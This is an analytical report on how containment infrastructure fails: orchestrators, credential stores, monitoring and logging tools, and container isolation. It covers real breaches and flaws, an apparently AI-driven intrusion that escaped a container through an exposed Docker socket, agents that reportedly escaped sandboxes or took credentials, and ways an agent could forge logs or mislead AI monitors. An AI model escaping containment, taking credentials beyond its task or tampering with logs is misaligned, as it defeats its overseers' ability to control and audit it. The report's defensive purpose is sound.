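Early detection doesn't always help. Code Spaces, a company that stored software developers' code, learned of an intruder within hours and still lost its business. The blog post *Code Spaces destroyed in wake of extortion demand* (Dissent, 2014) preserves the notice the company put on its website.

On 17 June 2014, somebody flooded Code Spaces' servers with traffic. The company was used to such attacks, but this time an intruder had also entered its Amazon control panel and left messages that led to a demand for a large fee. Staff changed the passwords, but the intruder had already created spare logins and began deleting things on seeing the attempt to recover the account. By the time staff regained control, the intruder had deleted most of the company's data, machine configurations and backups. The losses included what the company called its offsite backups, presumably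 because the same panel controlled them. This all took about 12 hours. Code Spaces announced that it could not afford to continue and would stop trading.

According to the notice, the intruder never logged in to the company's machines because that required private keys the intruder did not have. But someone with access to the control panel could delete the machines without logging in to them, so a stronger boundary around the machines would not have saved anything the intruder destroyed.

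Both codes therefore indicate misuse of a management component. The notice does not explain how the intruder got into the panel, but a guessed password or a stolen key would lead to the same codes, since in either case the intruder used the panel as an administrator would. The case is evidence against the detection claim, because the company knew about the intruder and acted. Its response failed because staff and the intruder were using the same controls, and the intruder had prepared for a password change.

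### The Snowflake customer thefts, 2024

Stealing data from customers of Snowflake, a cloud data storage and analysis company, took less technical skill than forging Microsoft's tokens. Between February and October 2024, a group of criminals used stolen logins to take data from at least 165 organisations, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty to Hacking U.S. Cloud Storage Provider*. They copied billions of records, including bank details, passport numbers and call histories, and threatened to publish them. Victims paid over $2.5 million in ransoms and suffered more than $9.5 million in losses. These figures exclude harm to the victims' own customers, who numbered at least 100 million.

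The Justice Department did not name the storage company, but Krebs on Security (2026) identified it as Snowflake. One of the criminals, Connor Moucka, pleaded guilty in August 2026 and admitted stealing the call and text records of more than 100 million customers of AT&T, a US phone company.

The passwords came from computers outside Snowflake. SecurityWeek's *Snowflake Attacks* reports that Mandiant, a security company investigating the breach, traced them to infostealers, which are malicious programs that collect saved passwords. Some of the credentials were several years old, according to CyberScoop. A password alone was enough to log in because the affected customers did not require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Snowflake has since made a second factor compulsory on all accounts, Krebs (2026) reports in *U.S. Soldier Gets 70 Months in Prison for AT&T, Verizon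 Extortions*.

Both codes are again the misuse of a management component, because the thieves logged in with other people's credentials. The missing second factor might look like a boundary left open by choice, but the thieves still needed those credentials to get in. An infected computer was an earlier failure, but it isn't coded because the coding rule starts with the first failure inside the infrastructure that held the data.

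According to SecurityWeek, Mandiant found no evidence that the thieves had broken into Snowflake's own systems. Stronger separation between Snowflake's customers would not have stopped thieves who logged in as those customers. The existing separation did limit what each login could open, so the thieves needed logins for every organisation they robbed. Storm-0558, by contrast, could have used its one key against almost any organisation with Microsoft email.

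### A similar campaign in 2026

Second factors and better logs have not ended thefts of this kind. Google reports that an extortion group it calls UNC6671 emerged in early 2026 and concentrates on Microsoft 365 and Okta, a service that manages staff logins for other companies. Once the group has access, it uses scripts to copy corporate data. Google believes the group has targeted dozens of organisations in North America, Australia and the UK, but this is a count of targets rather than confirmed thefts, so it cannot be compared with the 165 Snowflake customers. The approach is similar, however, in that the group goes after the systems that control who may log in. AI evaluators are exposed in the same way, as the theft of METR's key in March 2026 showed. Later that year, OpenAI's test agents themselves took credentials at Hugging Face.

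## What has happened when an orchestrator or its configuration interface was exposed?

The intruder at Code Spaces could delete the company's machines without logging in to any of them, because the control panel had authority over them all. An orchestrator has similar authority over containers. Since 2018 criminals have taken over many exposed orchestrators, mostly to mine cryptocurrency. Researchers have also found flaws that would have given an intruder control of well-run clusters.

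### How authority flows through Kubernetes

Kubernetes runs containers on a group of machines called a cluster. Each machine is a node. The smallest thing Kubernetes can start on a node is a pod, which holds one or more containers. Four parts of the system matter most here:

- The API server accepts orders from people, from programs and from the cluster's other components.
- The database, usually one called etcd, stores the state of the cluster. This includes Secrets, the passwords and keys that workloads use.
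- The kubelet, a program on every node, starts that node's containers and keeps them running.
- Service accounts are identities for workloads. By default a pod receives a token for one, which lets a program in the pod send requests to the API server.

To run three copies of a website, a developer sends a request to the API server, which checks the developer's identity and permission to create pods. It then applies the cluster's admission rules, such as a ban on privileged containers. If the request passes, the API server records it in the database, a scheduler picks a node for each copy, and the kubelets on those nodes start the containers.

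Someone with full control of the API server therefore does not need to break out of a container. Kubernetes lets engineers run commands inside a running container to fix problems, and an intruder with administrator rights can do the same in every container in the cluster. The intruder can also read every Secret or create a new container with access to a node's files, and the isolation boundary does not fail in any of these cases.

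The components behind the API server are almost as powerful. Kubernetes' *Securing a Cluster* equates write access to the database with full control of the cluster. Anyone who can reach a kubelet directly can run commands in all the containers on its node. Kubelets accept anonymous requests by default, although most managed Kubernetes providers change this setting. Requests sent straight to the database or a kubelet skip the admission rules and do not appear in Kubernetes' audit log.

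Permissions can also be broader than they look. According to Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices*, anyone who may create pods in a namespace can also use its Secrets and act as any of its service accounts through a new pod. An add-on with permission to view all Secrets is in effect a cluster administrator. Both illustrate the auditing difficulty that Saltzer and Schroeder described.

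### Tesla's unprotected console, 2018

In January 2018, researchers at RedLock, a cloud security startup, found credentials for Tesla's Amazon cloud account exposed to the internet (Hackett, 2018, *Tesla Hackers Hijacked Amazon Cloud Account to Mine Cryptocurrency*). Tesla had a Kubernetes console with no password, and the credentials were inside one of the pods it managed, according to RedLock's account in CircleID (2018). Other people had already found the console and were mining cryptocurrency at Tesla's expense.

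The credentials also gave access to a storage folder of telemetry, mapping and vehicle servicing data. RedLock did not establish whether the intruders had copied any of it. Tesla said the impact seemed limited to internal engineering test cars and that it had found no sign of harm to customer privacy or vehicle safety.

Both codes are the misuse of a management component, since the intruders operated the console themselves and access to the exposed data depended on a stored credential. They did not have to break through a container's isolation. The case also gives the detection claim some support, because the intruders appeared to keep their processor use low to avoid attention, and Tesla learned about them from RedLock. But RedLock could not tell how long they had been there, so it is unclear how much harm an earlier alarm would have prevented.

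RedLock had found similar intrusions at the insurer Aviva and the security company Gemalto. It estimated that 8% of organisations using public clouds had suffered one, though it sold protection against them.

### A flaw in the API server, 2018

Tesla could have kept the intruders out by requiring a password. In December 2018, the Kubernetes developers disclosed CVE-2018-1002105, a flaw that affected even operators who had not made that mistake.

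The Kubernetes API server forwards some requests to other servers, including kubelets, using its own credentials. NVD's *CVE-2018-1002105 Detail* (2018), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes how the API server mishandled certain errors. The flaw made the API server a confused deputy, because a requester could keep using the connection to send their own requests with the API server's authority. In the default configuration, even users who had not logged in could make calls that allowed this, according to Tenable's *Kubernetes Privilege Escalation Vulnerability Publicly Disclosed (CVE-2018-1002105)*. Every version of Kubernetes up to that point needed an update, and OSV's *CVE-2018-1002105* (2018) gives the flaw a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

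Neither Tenable nor the government database reports an attack that used the flaw. This is weak evidence that there were none, because the unauthorised requests left no entry in the API server's logs. The servers that received the requests might have logged them, but those entries would look the same as legitimate ones. Even an operator who updated promptly would have had trouble telling whether somebody had got in earlier.

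### IngressNightmare, 2025

A component called an ingress controller sets up the routes by which visitors reach websites inside a cluster. The Kubernetes project maintained one of the most popular ingress controllers, ingress-nginx. It included a checker that tested each proposed route for errors before it took effect.

Only the API server was supposed to send routes to the checker, but the checker accepted them from anything that could connect to it. Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found that a malicious route could make the checker run an intruder's code, which Wiz's *IngressNightmare* classes as unauthenticated remote code execution. By default, the controller could read all the Secrets in the cluster, so whoever took it over could probably take over everything else. The researchers were surprised that the controller's designers had not applied the principle of least privilege.

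The Kubernetes project warned in *Ingress-nginx CVE-2025-1974* (2025) that any program on the pod network, which connects a cluster's pods, had a good chance of taking over the cluster without credentials. This matters for AI containment because an agent's sandbox is often a pod. If the operator had not restricted traffic between pods, an agent in a vulnerable cluster could have attacked the ingress-nginx controller without leaving its sandbox. A stronger sandbox such as gVisor would not have prevented this by itself, but a network rule as strict as METR's default for sandboxes should have.

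Wiz calculated that 43% of cloud environments were vulnerable, which roughly matches the Kubernetes project's estimate that over 40% of clusters used ingress-nginx. In most of these, an intruder would first have needed access to the internal network. Wiz also found more than 6,500 clusters, some belonging to Fortune 500 companies, whose vulnerable checkers were open to the internet. Four days after the disclosure, VulnCheck (2025), a company that tracks vulnerabilities, judged that there weren't many vulnerable systems on the internet, but gave no number. It still thought the access was valuable enough to be worth attackers' effort. The 6,500 figure is therefore a better guide to how many clusters outsiders could have attacked directly, while the 43% is more relevant to an agent already inside the network.

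Researchers found these flaws, and an advisory from NCSC Ireland, the Irish government's cybersecurity centre, stated at the time that they were not on the list of flaws known to be used in attacks. The advisory classifies the most serious one as "Improper Isolation or Compartmentalization", although the failure was in a management component and no container or virtual machine failed. Anyone who counted isolation failures by these official labels would therefore misclassify this one.

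Wiz reported the first flaws on 31 December 2024, and in January its researchers found ways around three of the proposed fixes. The developers eventually removed the test that had run the malicious code, and published the updates on 24 March 2025. They later scheduled ingress-nginx for retirement in March 2026, after which it would get no more security fixes.

### The attacks on Ray clusters, 2023 to 2025

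Ray is an open-source framework that orchestrates AI workloads by dividing them among the machines of a cluster. Its job interface has no login, so anyone who can connect to it can submit jobs. Ray's maintainers consider this a design choice. They intend Ray for strictly controlled networks and tell users to enforce security outside the cluster. Public vulnerability databases still list the missing login as a flaw, and no update directly fixes it.

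Attackers have exploited it since September 2023, according to *IronErn440*, an entry in the malware catalogue Malpedia. Oligo Security made the attacks public in March 2024, reporting that intruders had compromised thousands of Ray servers, where they mined cryptocurrency, stole secrets and copied data from AI workloads.

Oligo discovered another campaign in November 2025. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) suggests it may have begun in September 2024. The intruders submitted jobs as an ordinary user would, then had Ray's scheduler run their program on every machine in the cluster. This let them move between machines without stealing more credentials. They were particularly interested in clusters with Nvidia A100s, expensive chips for AI work. Lumelsky and Elbaz concluded from needless comments in the intruders' code that a language model had written some of it.

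The campaign was hard to notice and stop. The intruders used about 60% of a cluster's processors, which left enough for the owner's work to continue. On one cluster, their mining program occupied 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory while Ray's dashboard showed the GPUs as idle. The intruders distributed their software through GitLab, a code-sharing site, until it removed their account on 5 November. By 10 November they were using GitHub instead.

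The number of clusters the attackers entered is unknown. Lumelsky and Elbaz give two figures for the number of Ray servers exposed to the internet, more than 200,000 and more than 230,000, up from a few thousand at the time of the first report. The figures come from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines. They include decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and Oligo had confirmed only a portion of the servers as vulnerable or compromised.

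Ray's maintainers would presumably call these cases boundaries left open, since users had ignored the instruction to put Ray behind a controlled network. Under the coding rule, they count as misuse of a management component, because the intruders sent commands directly to the scheduler, just as the intruders at Tesla used the company's console. Counting them as open boundaries would remove the largest set of real attacks in this part of the record from the evidence for the entry claim, but it would not make isolation look weaker. At Tesla and in the Ray campaigns, the intruders got in through an interface that required no login, so a better container would not have kept them out.

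### Azurescape, 2021

Unit 42's *Finding Azurescape* describes a real failure of isolation that researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks found in Azure Container Instances, a Microsoft service that runs containers for customers who do not want to manage servers. Almost anybody could become a customer, so Microsoft had to expect malicious containers and gave each customer's container its own virtual machine. But the virtual machines were nodes in shared Kubernetes clusters. The cluster the researchers examined had about 120 nodes and about 100 customer pods, all under one API server.

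The researchers first broke out of the container. Microsoft was using an October 2016 version of runC, the program that starts and isolates containers, which had at least two publicly known flaws that allowed breakouts. The researchers had written code to demonstrate one of these flaws in 2019, and a polished version of that code gave them control of the virtual machine.

At that point the outer boundary was still holding. The machine held no other customers' containers, and the researchers' attempts to contact neighbouring machines failed, probably because of a firewall. They tried to use a known Kubernetes flaw from 2018, but Microsoft had already fixed it. Unit 42 notes that such services are designed to tolerate a container breakout, because the virtual machine is what separates customers.

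The researchers then got past that barrier through the management layer. A Microsoft relay service passed customers' commands to their containers and attached its own service account token to each command, so the token arrived on a machine that the researchers controlled. The machine didn't need the token, and Unit 42 suspects that it was a relic of an older design. The token could be used to run commands in any pod in the cluster, including the one that contained the API server. The researchers used it to become administrators of the cluster, which meant they could control every customer's containers.

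After Microsoft stopped the relay from sending its token, the researchers found a server-side request forgery flaw in the same relay. The relay trusted an address that the customer's machine could alter, and by altering it the researchers could again run commands on the API server. Microsoft fixed this by making the relay check the address.

Palo Alto Networks (2021) knew of no attack that had used Azurescape. According to TechTarget, Microsoft notified customers whose containers had run on the same clusters as the researchers' own and advised them to revoke privileged credentials deployed before 31 August.

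Under the coding rule, Azurescape's first failure was a defeated isolation boundary, and its second code is misuse of a management component. It therefore counts against the entry claim and for the damage claim. The first failure is coded this way because the container was in place and working as configured, and the researchers got through by exploiting a flaw in it. The runtime was nearly five years out of date, and maintenance is a management task, but if every late update counted as a management failure, hardly any known flaw could count against a boundary.

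The researchers had to control the virtual machine before they could use either route, so a better container would have blocked both. Fixing the relay would also have blocked both routes, leaving the researchers in control of a virtual machine that held only their own container.

In November 2021 other researchers again escaped from a container in the same service, because it still used an old version of runC under some conditions. groompang's *Azure Container Instances Escape (EN)* (2022) reports that they could not reach other customers' resources, because each account had its own node. They were still looking for a way to take over the cluster when Microsoft updated runC and ended their research, so they may have missed one. Container isolation failed in both cases, but researchers reached other customers only in the first, where they also found a usable flaw in the orchestrator's services.

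### AI-driven intrusions in 2026

In May 2026 Sysdig, a company that sells software for detecting attacks on containers, recorded two intrusions that it attributes to AI agents. Both began with a flaw in marimo, a notebook program that lets people write and run code in a web browser. In the 10 May intrusion, the agent used the notebook to collect cloud credentials and then copied an internal database. The intrusion took less than an hour, according to Sysdig, and the agent did not attack the orchestrator.

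The second intrusion, on 29 May, targeted the container system and the orchestrator. Clark (2026), in *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane*, infers from the intruder's behavior that an AI agent was in charge. The intruder obeyed an instruction planted in an error message, which a human reader would have skipped over. It also sent harmless samples first to check that its method of delivering code worked.

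The agent looked for several ways out of the container at once. One depended on a kernel flaw and was unavailable on this machine. Another was an exposed Docker socket, as in AISI's escape tests. The agent used the socket to start privileged containers, through which it read the host's password file and a private login key. It also took the application pod's service account token and used it to read stored Secrets, including database passwords, Amazon keys and a key for OpenAI's models. Clark describes this as the cluster's entire store of Secrets, although the detailed account covers only one namespace.

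The agent gained its foothold through a flaw in the notebook, but the notebook was the workload, not part of the containment machinery. Containment first failed at the exposed socket, which the coding rule counts as misuse of a management component. The second code comes from the stolen token. The kernel route was closed, and the agent got out of the container without defeating a working boundary.

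The planted instruction suggests that Sysdig was watching a decoy, though Clark does not say so. If it was, no real company lost its Secrets, and whoever built the decoy chose which weaknesses the agent would find. The case would then be good evidence of what an AI-driven intruder tries, but not of how often real clusters have an exposed socket or an overprivileged token.

Clark acknowledges that none of the techniques were new, but Sysdig had not previously seen an AI agent combine a container escape with the theft of an orchestrator's Secrets. According to Sysdig, human attackers seldom do this because it takes considerable expertise. The agent on 29 May was an outsider's tool, not a model escaping from a test, but like a contained agent, it started with the ability to run commands inside a container. An evaluator who leaves a Docker socket or a powerful token in a sandbox can therefore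 no longer rely on the agent lacking the skill to use it.

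## How have logging and monitoring systems failed?

Operators rely on logging and monitoring to reveal failures in the rest of the infrastructure. These systems can fail because an intruder gets in through the monitoring software, because the software misses what the intruder does, or because nobody acts on its alarms. Charnock and colleagues' list of monitoring failures covers missed activity and late review, but not entry through the monitor. Cases of such entry are evidence for the entry claim, while missed activity and ignored alarms are evidence for the detection claim.

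### SolarWinds, 2020

US federal agencies and Fortune 500 companies used Orion, software from SolarWinds, to monitor the health of their networks, according to Krebs on Security (2020). In December 2020 SolarWinds acknowledged that intruders had put malicious code into Orion's updates. The updates went out between March and June, SecurityWeek reports. Reuters' *IT firm at centre of global hack* describes almost nine months of unnoticed spying. In a joint statement published by CISA (2021), US agencies judged that the intruders were probably Russian and were gathering intelligence.

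Unlike Tesla, which had left a console without a password, Orion's customers were following security advice when they let the intruders in by installing an update from their usual supplier.

Reports of the number of victims range from fewer than 100 to 18,000 because some count customers who were hacked and others count customers who might have installed an affected version of Orion. SolarWinds said that about 33,000 of its more than 300,000 customers used Orion and, based on download records, that fewer than 18,000 might have installed an affected version. In *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, SolarWinds objected that news reports had treated 18,000 as the number of customers hacked, which the company put at fewer than 100. The US government counted roughly 100 companies and nine federal agencies, according to SecurityWeek. By either count, the intruders pursued fewer than 1%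 of the customers who had downloaded their code.

The code had to contact the intruders over the internet before they could use it, so it was harmless on an Orion server that could not connect. A strict egress rule could have stopped this intrusion, even though it began in the management layer.

For each victim, the first code is the misuse of a management component, which supports the entry claim. The second would depend on what the intruders did next in each network. The case also supports the detection claim. Orion was built to show whether networks were working, so its failure to detect the spies is unsurprising, but the victims' security teams missed them too. A monitoring server regularly contacts many other machines, so an intruder's connections from it can look routine. SolarWinds disclosed the problem five days after FireEye, a security company, announced that it had been breached.

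### Why monitoring software runs almost everywhere

To get a complete record, an operator has to collect data from every machine. The program that does this often runs with administrator rights because it must read other programs' logs and activity, which ordinary programs aren't allowed to do. The operator also has to let the program's traffic out so that it can send the data to a central store. The program must accept whatever other programs write, including text written by an intruder, because a record without the intruder's actions would be of little use. An intruder can therefore easily reach a flaw in such a program and gains a lot of power by exploiting it.

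A flaw in Log4j shows the danger of logging an intruder's text. Log4j is ready-made logging code that developers have built into millions of systems, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board, whose first review was about Log4j. The flaw, known as Log4Shell, became public in December 2021. Log4j treated certain text in a log message as an instruction to fetch something from another computer, and an outsider could use this to run code on the machine keeping the log. Websites often log what visitors type, so the outsider might not need an account.

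The library with the Log4Shell flaw runs inside another program and has that program's permissions, so the layer the flaw belongs to depends on the program. In a shop's website, it is a flaw in the workload, like the one in the marimo notebook, and gives an intruder a foothold, while in an orchestrator's dashboard it would be a flaw in the management layer. The library is hard to remove because an operator may not know which programs contain it. The Board expected unpatched copies to survive for a decade or longer, according to The Record's *First Cyber Safety Review Board report*.

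AI evaluators face the same problem, because their logging programs must handle text that an agent chose.

### OMIGOD, 2021

Wiz's *"Secret" Agent Exposes Azure Customers To Unauthorized Code Execution* explains that Azure, Microsoft's cloud, silently installed a monitoring program called Open Management Infrastructure (OMI) when customers turned on log collection or certain other services for a Linux virtual machine. OMI ran as root, the Linux account with full control of a machine. iTnews' *Azure drops vulnerable bots in customer environments by default* describes OMI as poorly documented and the work of only about 20 contributors.

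In September 2021 Wiz disclosed four flaws in OMI and named them OMIGOD. The most serious scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity. Any user of the virtual machine could send OMI requests, and so could outsiders if the configuration allowed external access. The flaws could therefore give full control of the machine to someone with a minor account, or in some cases no account at all. Customers were unlikely to update a program they did not know they had. A researcher quoted in TechTarget's *‘OMIGOD’ vulnerabilities put Azure customers at risk* called OMI "just one example" of software that cloud companies install silently.

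The flaws were in a management component and did not affect the hypervisor. An intruder who took over a virtual machine through OMI would still be inside it, but would have access to any credentials and logs stored there. An evaluator who gave each agent its own virtual machine would be much less exposed than one who ran many agents' containers on one machine, where one agent might take over the others.

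### Fluent Bit, 2024 and 2025

Intruders can also use a flaw in logging software to change the evidence against them. Fluent Bit collects logs in cloud and container systems and forwards them, often to the tools security teams use to look for attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Flaws Expose Risks in Fluent Bit Logging Agent* reports that it has been deployed more than 15 billion times, presumably including many repeat installations.

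A flaw found in 2024 could let an intruder crash Fluent Bit, extract information or run code, according to Cyberwarzone's *New Fluent Bit Flaws Expose Cloud to RCE and Stealthy Infrastructure Intrusions*. In 2025 Oligo Security disclosed several more, one of which had been in the software for more than eight years. Oligo's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Fluent Bit Expose Cloud Environments to Remote Takeover* warns that an intruder could use these flaws to run code, choose which events Fluent Bit records, erase or rewrite entries, and add false ones to mislead investigators.

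Oligo's findings concern what an intruder could do. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, notes that exploiting many of the flaws Oligo found requires network access to Fluent Bit. An agent whose sandbox can reach only its sibling containers may not have that access. But if an agent did take over the logging program, it could forge the logs, and the operator could no longer use them to find out what the agent had done. METR advises letting only Middleman write to its own traffic log, which addresses the same risk.

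Cyberwarzone lists several precautions that can reduce the risk, including running Fluent Bit without root privileges and making its configuration files read-only. Both follow the principle of least privilege, since a program that forwards logs does not need full control of the machine that produced them.

### Tools that record what AI agents do

Developers of AI agents use tracing tools to record each prompt, reply and action so they can find out why an agent went wrong. These records may contain confidential data, and the tools may store access keys for AI models. Several flaws in tracing tools became public in 2026.

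LangSmith, one of the largest such tools, handles nearly a billion events a day, according to Miggo Security's *Hack the AI Brain*. Miggo, a security company, found that an attacker could take over a LangSmith user's account by getting them to click a malicious link. The link sent the user's access token to the attacker, who could then do anything in LangSmith that the user was allowed to do, according to Debian's *CVE-2026-25750*. Miggo reported the flaw on 1 December 2025. LangChain, the company behind LangSmith, fixed its hosted service by 15 December and released an update for customers running their own copies on 20 December.

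Two other flaws were in the code that developers add to their own servers to send agents' records to LangSmith. GCVE's *CVE-2026-25528* (2026) classifies one as server-side request forgery, the class of flaw that analysts believe Thompson used against Capital One. The other could make an agent's server upload one of its files to LangSmith as part of a record. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-59152* notes that only someone with permission to read the records could then retrieve the file, but this might be a contractor or a junior team member.

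Langfuse, an open-source alternative, had a flaw that could reveal a stored key for an AI model to an ordinary project member. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-41487* rates its severity as moderate, at 5.4, because the attacker had to belong to the project already. But an outsider who stole a member's password could also exploit the flaw, and the theft of METR's key showed how expensive a leaked model key can be.

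Some developers have made their tools safer by default. Agent Security Index's *Agent audit & observability* reports that Arize Phoenix, another tracing tool, changed its defaults on 30 October 2026. By default, a new installation now accepts connections only from its own machine and requires a login for any connections the operator allows from elsewhere. The operator must also replace the default administrator password before first use. Operators can still choose to expose the dashboard to the internet without a login.

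Intruders have obtained agents' records in at least one case. In October 2026 Warp, which makes software for directing AI coding agents, disclosed that someone had exploited one of its suppliers and exposed agents' logs and usage data. Bot Mutiny's *Warp Breach Exposes AI Agent Logs, Telemetry* (2026) relays the chief executive's estimate that about 1% of users might be affected. That would be at least 8,000 people, since Warp's website lists at least 800,000 users. Warp did not say whether the data included source code, prompts or credentials. It also isn't clear what the supplier did for Warp, so the case cannot yet be given a code.

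These reports describe exposed data and credentials. None describes a tracing tool that failed to record an agent's actions, which would be the more serious failure for containment.

### Microsoft's missing logs, 2024

Microsoft's cloud logging failed to collect some customers' security logs between 2 and 19 September 2024, as Business Insider first reported. According to Heimdal Security, which cites Microsoft's preliminary review, engineers fixing a bug in the log collection service exposed an unrelated bug in a monitoring program, which then failed to upload some of the logs. Microsoft noticed the problem on 5 September and periodically restarted the program, according to Petri's *Microsoft Loses Over Two Weeks of Security Logs for Cloud Services*, but the gaps continued for another two weeks.

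The missing data included sign-in records from Entra, Microsoft's identity service. Alerts from Sentinel, a product that detects attacks, may also have been incomplete. A customer could have lost both the alert about an attack and the records needed to investigate it. Microsoft said that no security compromise had caused the problem and that it had notified all affected customers. But Cybersecurity Dive reports that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of two customers that had lost data and had not been notified.

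This was an outage rather than a breach, so it gets no code. It is unclear whether it did any harm, because customers would have needed the missing logs to find out. Such a gap is easy to overlook because most alarms respond to something in the logs, and a log with no suspicious entries looks the same whether nothing happened or the collector failed. Operators can guard against this by generating a harmless test event at regular intervals and raising an alarm if it doesn't appear in the logs.

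A record can also be missing because nobody arranged to keep it. For example, most of Storm-0558's victims had not bought the relevant mailbox log. Checking that the monitoring software was running would not reveal such a gap.

AI companies' monitoring of their own agents can also be incomplete. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that METR tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several weaknesses. OpenAI says in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) that it now monitors every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) of models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

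### Why people ignore alarms

An alarm is useful only if somebody investigates it in time, and false alarms make this difficult. Suppose an AI company runs 100,000 agent sessions a day, and one contains a real escape attempt. Suppose also that the company's monitor catches 99% of real attempts and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless sessions. Even a monitor this accurate would produce about 100 false alarms a day. At half an hour per alarm, investigating them all would take about 50 hours of work a day. After investigating 99 false alarms, staff might reasonably expect the next one to be false too.

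The company could make the monitor less sensitive, but it would then miss more real attempts. If the change cut false alarms from 100 a day to 10 and the share of real attempts caught from 99% to 80%, staff would have a manageable workload, but one real attempt in five would raise no alarm. The better setting depends on how many alarms staff would investigate.

Familiar noise helped hide the theft of METR's key, whereas State Department staff investigated their alert despite earlier false alarms. At OpenAI, no one heeded an alert in June 2026, before the company's test agents reached Hugging Face.

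AI companies can use software to sort alarms before people see them. OpenAI lists four automated layers that act before a human responds, including an AI reviewer and an agent that investigates. The automation lets a company examine far more activity than its staff could read, but each layer may dismiss a real alarm. An AI reviewer must also read text written by the agent it is checking, and that text could plausibly mislead the reviewer, as a planted instruction misled the agent that Sysdig studied.

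### Does monitoring prevent more harm than it causes?

Defenders of monitoring can reply that it prevents far more harm than it introduces. The ways people discovered the breaches described so far give this some support. The table adds an incident at WorkOS, which provides software to developers, where an AI agent took customer records from an internal sales tool. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) reports that a researcher later said the agent had escaped from a test sandbox.

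| Case | Time from first known access to discovery | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Code Spaces, 2014 | Hours | The intruder left messages |
| Tesla, 2018 | Unknown | Outside researchers found the open console |
| Capital One, 2019 | 117 days | A GitHub user emailed the bank |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Almost nine months | FireEye reported an intrusion into its own systems |
| Storm-0558, 2023 | At least a month | A customer's alarm flagged unusual mailbox access |
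| WorkOS, 2026 | Five days | The company noticed unusually many database queries |
| Warp, 2026 | Hours, according to the company | The company detected it |

The State Department and WorkOS detected intrusions through their own monitoring, and Warp apparently did too. These intrusions were discovered sooner than those at Capital One and SolarWinds, which went undetected for months. AISI also detected an agent incident of its own in 2026. But early detection did not always prevent harm, as at Code Spaces. WorkOS noticed the agent on the day it copied records in bulk, after five days of quieter access.

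Seven well-known cases cannot show how often monitoring works or give a ratio of harm prevented to harm caused. Companies have little reason to publicise an intrusion they stopped before it did harm, so monitoring's successes are probably underrepresented. Its worst failures, the intrusions nobody has discovered, are missing too.

Even so, the reply is a convincing argument against removing monitoring. Without the State Department's alarm, the Storm-0558 intrusion might have continued much longer. An AI evaluator who stopped monitoring would remove one possible way in, but would have little chance of noticing an agent that escaped by another route.

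However, the reply does not answer the entry claim. Orchestrators and credential stores also do more good than harm, yet they can still be where containment usually fails first. The value of monitoring also does not justify all the privileges that monitoring software holds. Collecting logs for Azure's customers did not require a program running as root to accept requests from every user of the machine.

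## How often has the isolation boundary itself given way?

Researchers have found serious flaws in every kind of isolation boundary, from containers to the processors they run on. Public reports of attackers using such flaws are much rarer, but include attacks on a leading hypervisor. In 2026, AI models escaped from virtual machines in tests, so the older record may understate the risk from a capable agent.

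### Three rounds of flaws in runC

Most container software uses runC, the program that was out of date in the Azurescape case, for the last step of creating a container. runC has administrator rights on the host while it sets up the isolation boundary, so a mistake at that point can give those rights to code in the container.

CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2019-003* (2019), from the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, warned of a flaw of this kind in runC that could let a malicious container gain administrator rights on the host. According to CERT-EU, Docker and three other common container programs used runC by default, and the flaw also affected cloud providers. Code demonstrating the attack was already public.

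A second serious flaw in runC gave containers access to the host's files through a reference that the program had accidentally left open, as a maintainer disclosed in *runc* (Sarai, 2024). The security company Snyk had found this flaw and three others in a related tool, and named the four Leaky Vessels. Orca Security found the vulnerable runC in 60% of cloud environments, according to *‘Leaky Vessels’ Docker Vulnerabilities Found in Many Cloud Environments* (Nisimi, 2024). *Leaky Vessels flaws allow hackers to escape Docker, runc containers* reports that Snyk saw no sign of real attacks. Nearly three months after the disclosure, CISA still rated exploitation as proof of concept only, according to the runC flaw's entry at GCVE.

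The third round came in November 2025, when *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 2025) disclosed three more flaws. All three involve bypassing runC's limits on writing to sensitive system files, and CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025) rates each 7.3 for severity. Kovacs, in *Runc Vulnerabilities Can Be Exploited to Escape Containers*, gives 4.0, but may have confused the score with version 4.0 of the scoring system. Kovacs found no evidence of real attacks.

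An attacker can exploit the 2025 flaws only by influencing how a container starts, for example by supplying a malicious image (the files a container starts from). An agent inside a running sandbox usually can't do this, but one allowed to build or start containers might. The flaws are therefore most dangerous on services that run containers for strangers. CNCF warns that an intruder who escapes a container might gain access to the node's kubelet, which controls the other pods on that machine.

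Criminals have used at least one container escape in real attacks. In 2021 Unit 42 described Siloscape, malware that escaped from Windows containers and then looked for a way to control the Kubernetes cluster. Unit 42 gained access to its command server and found 23 active victims. Like Azurescape, Siloscape is evidence against the entry claim and for the damage claim.

An attacker may also be able to exploit the kernel that containers share instead of attacking runC. In May 2026 a kernel zero-day called Dirty Frag became public. *Dirty Frag* describes running the demonstration code in a container and in a microVM. The microVM's isolation held because it had its own kernel. An operator who relied on containers would have been exposed until a fix was available, however carefully they had configured them.

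### The NVIDIA Container Toolkit

AI work often needs graphics processors (GPUs), which an ordinary container cannot use on its own. On machines with NVIDIA GPUs, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit usually connects the container to the GPU as the container starts. Like runC, the toolkit has high privileges on the host while it does this.

In September 2024 Wiz disclosed a flaw in NVIDIA's container toolkit with a severity of 9.0. A malicious container could change something after the toolkit had checked it but before the toolkit used it. Wiz estimated that about a third of cloud environments had a vulnerable version. NVIDIA's first fix was incomplete, so it had to issue another in February 2025. In July 2025 Wiz disclosed a second flaw, also rated 9.0, in which the toolkit trusted settings supplied by the container. Wiz estimated that 37% of cloud environments were vulnerable to this one.

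Wiz was describing its own research and reported no attacks. These flaws are still more relevant to AI containment than most, because GPU work tends to run behind the weaker kind of boundary, as it does on METR's platform.

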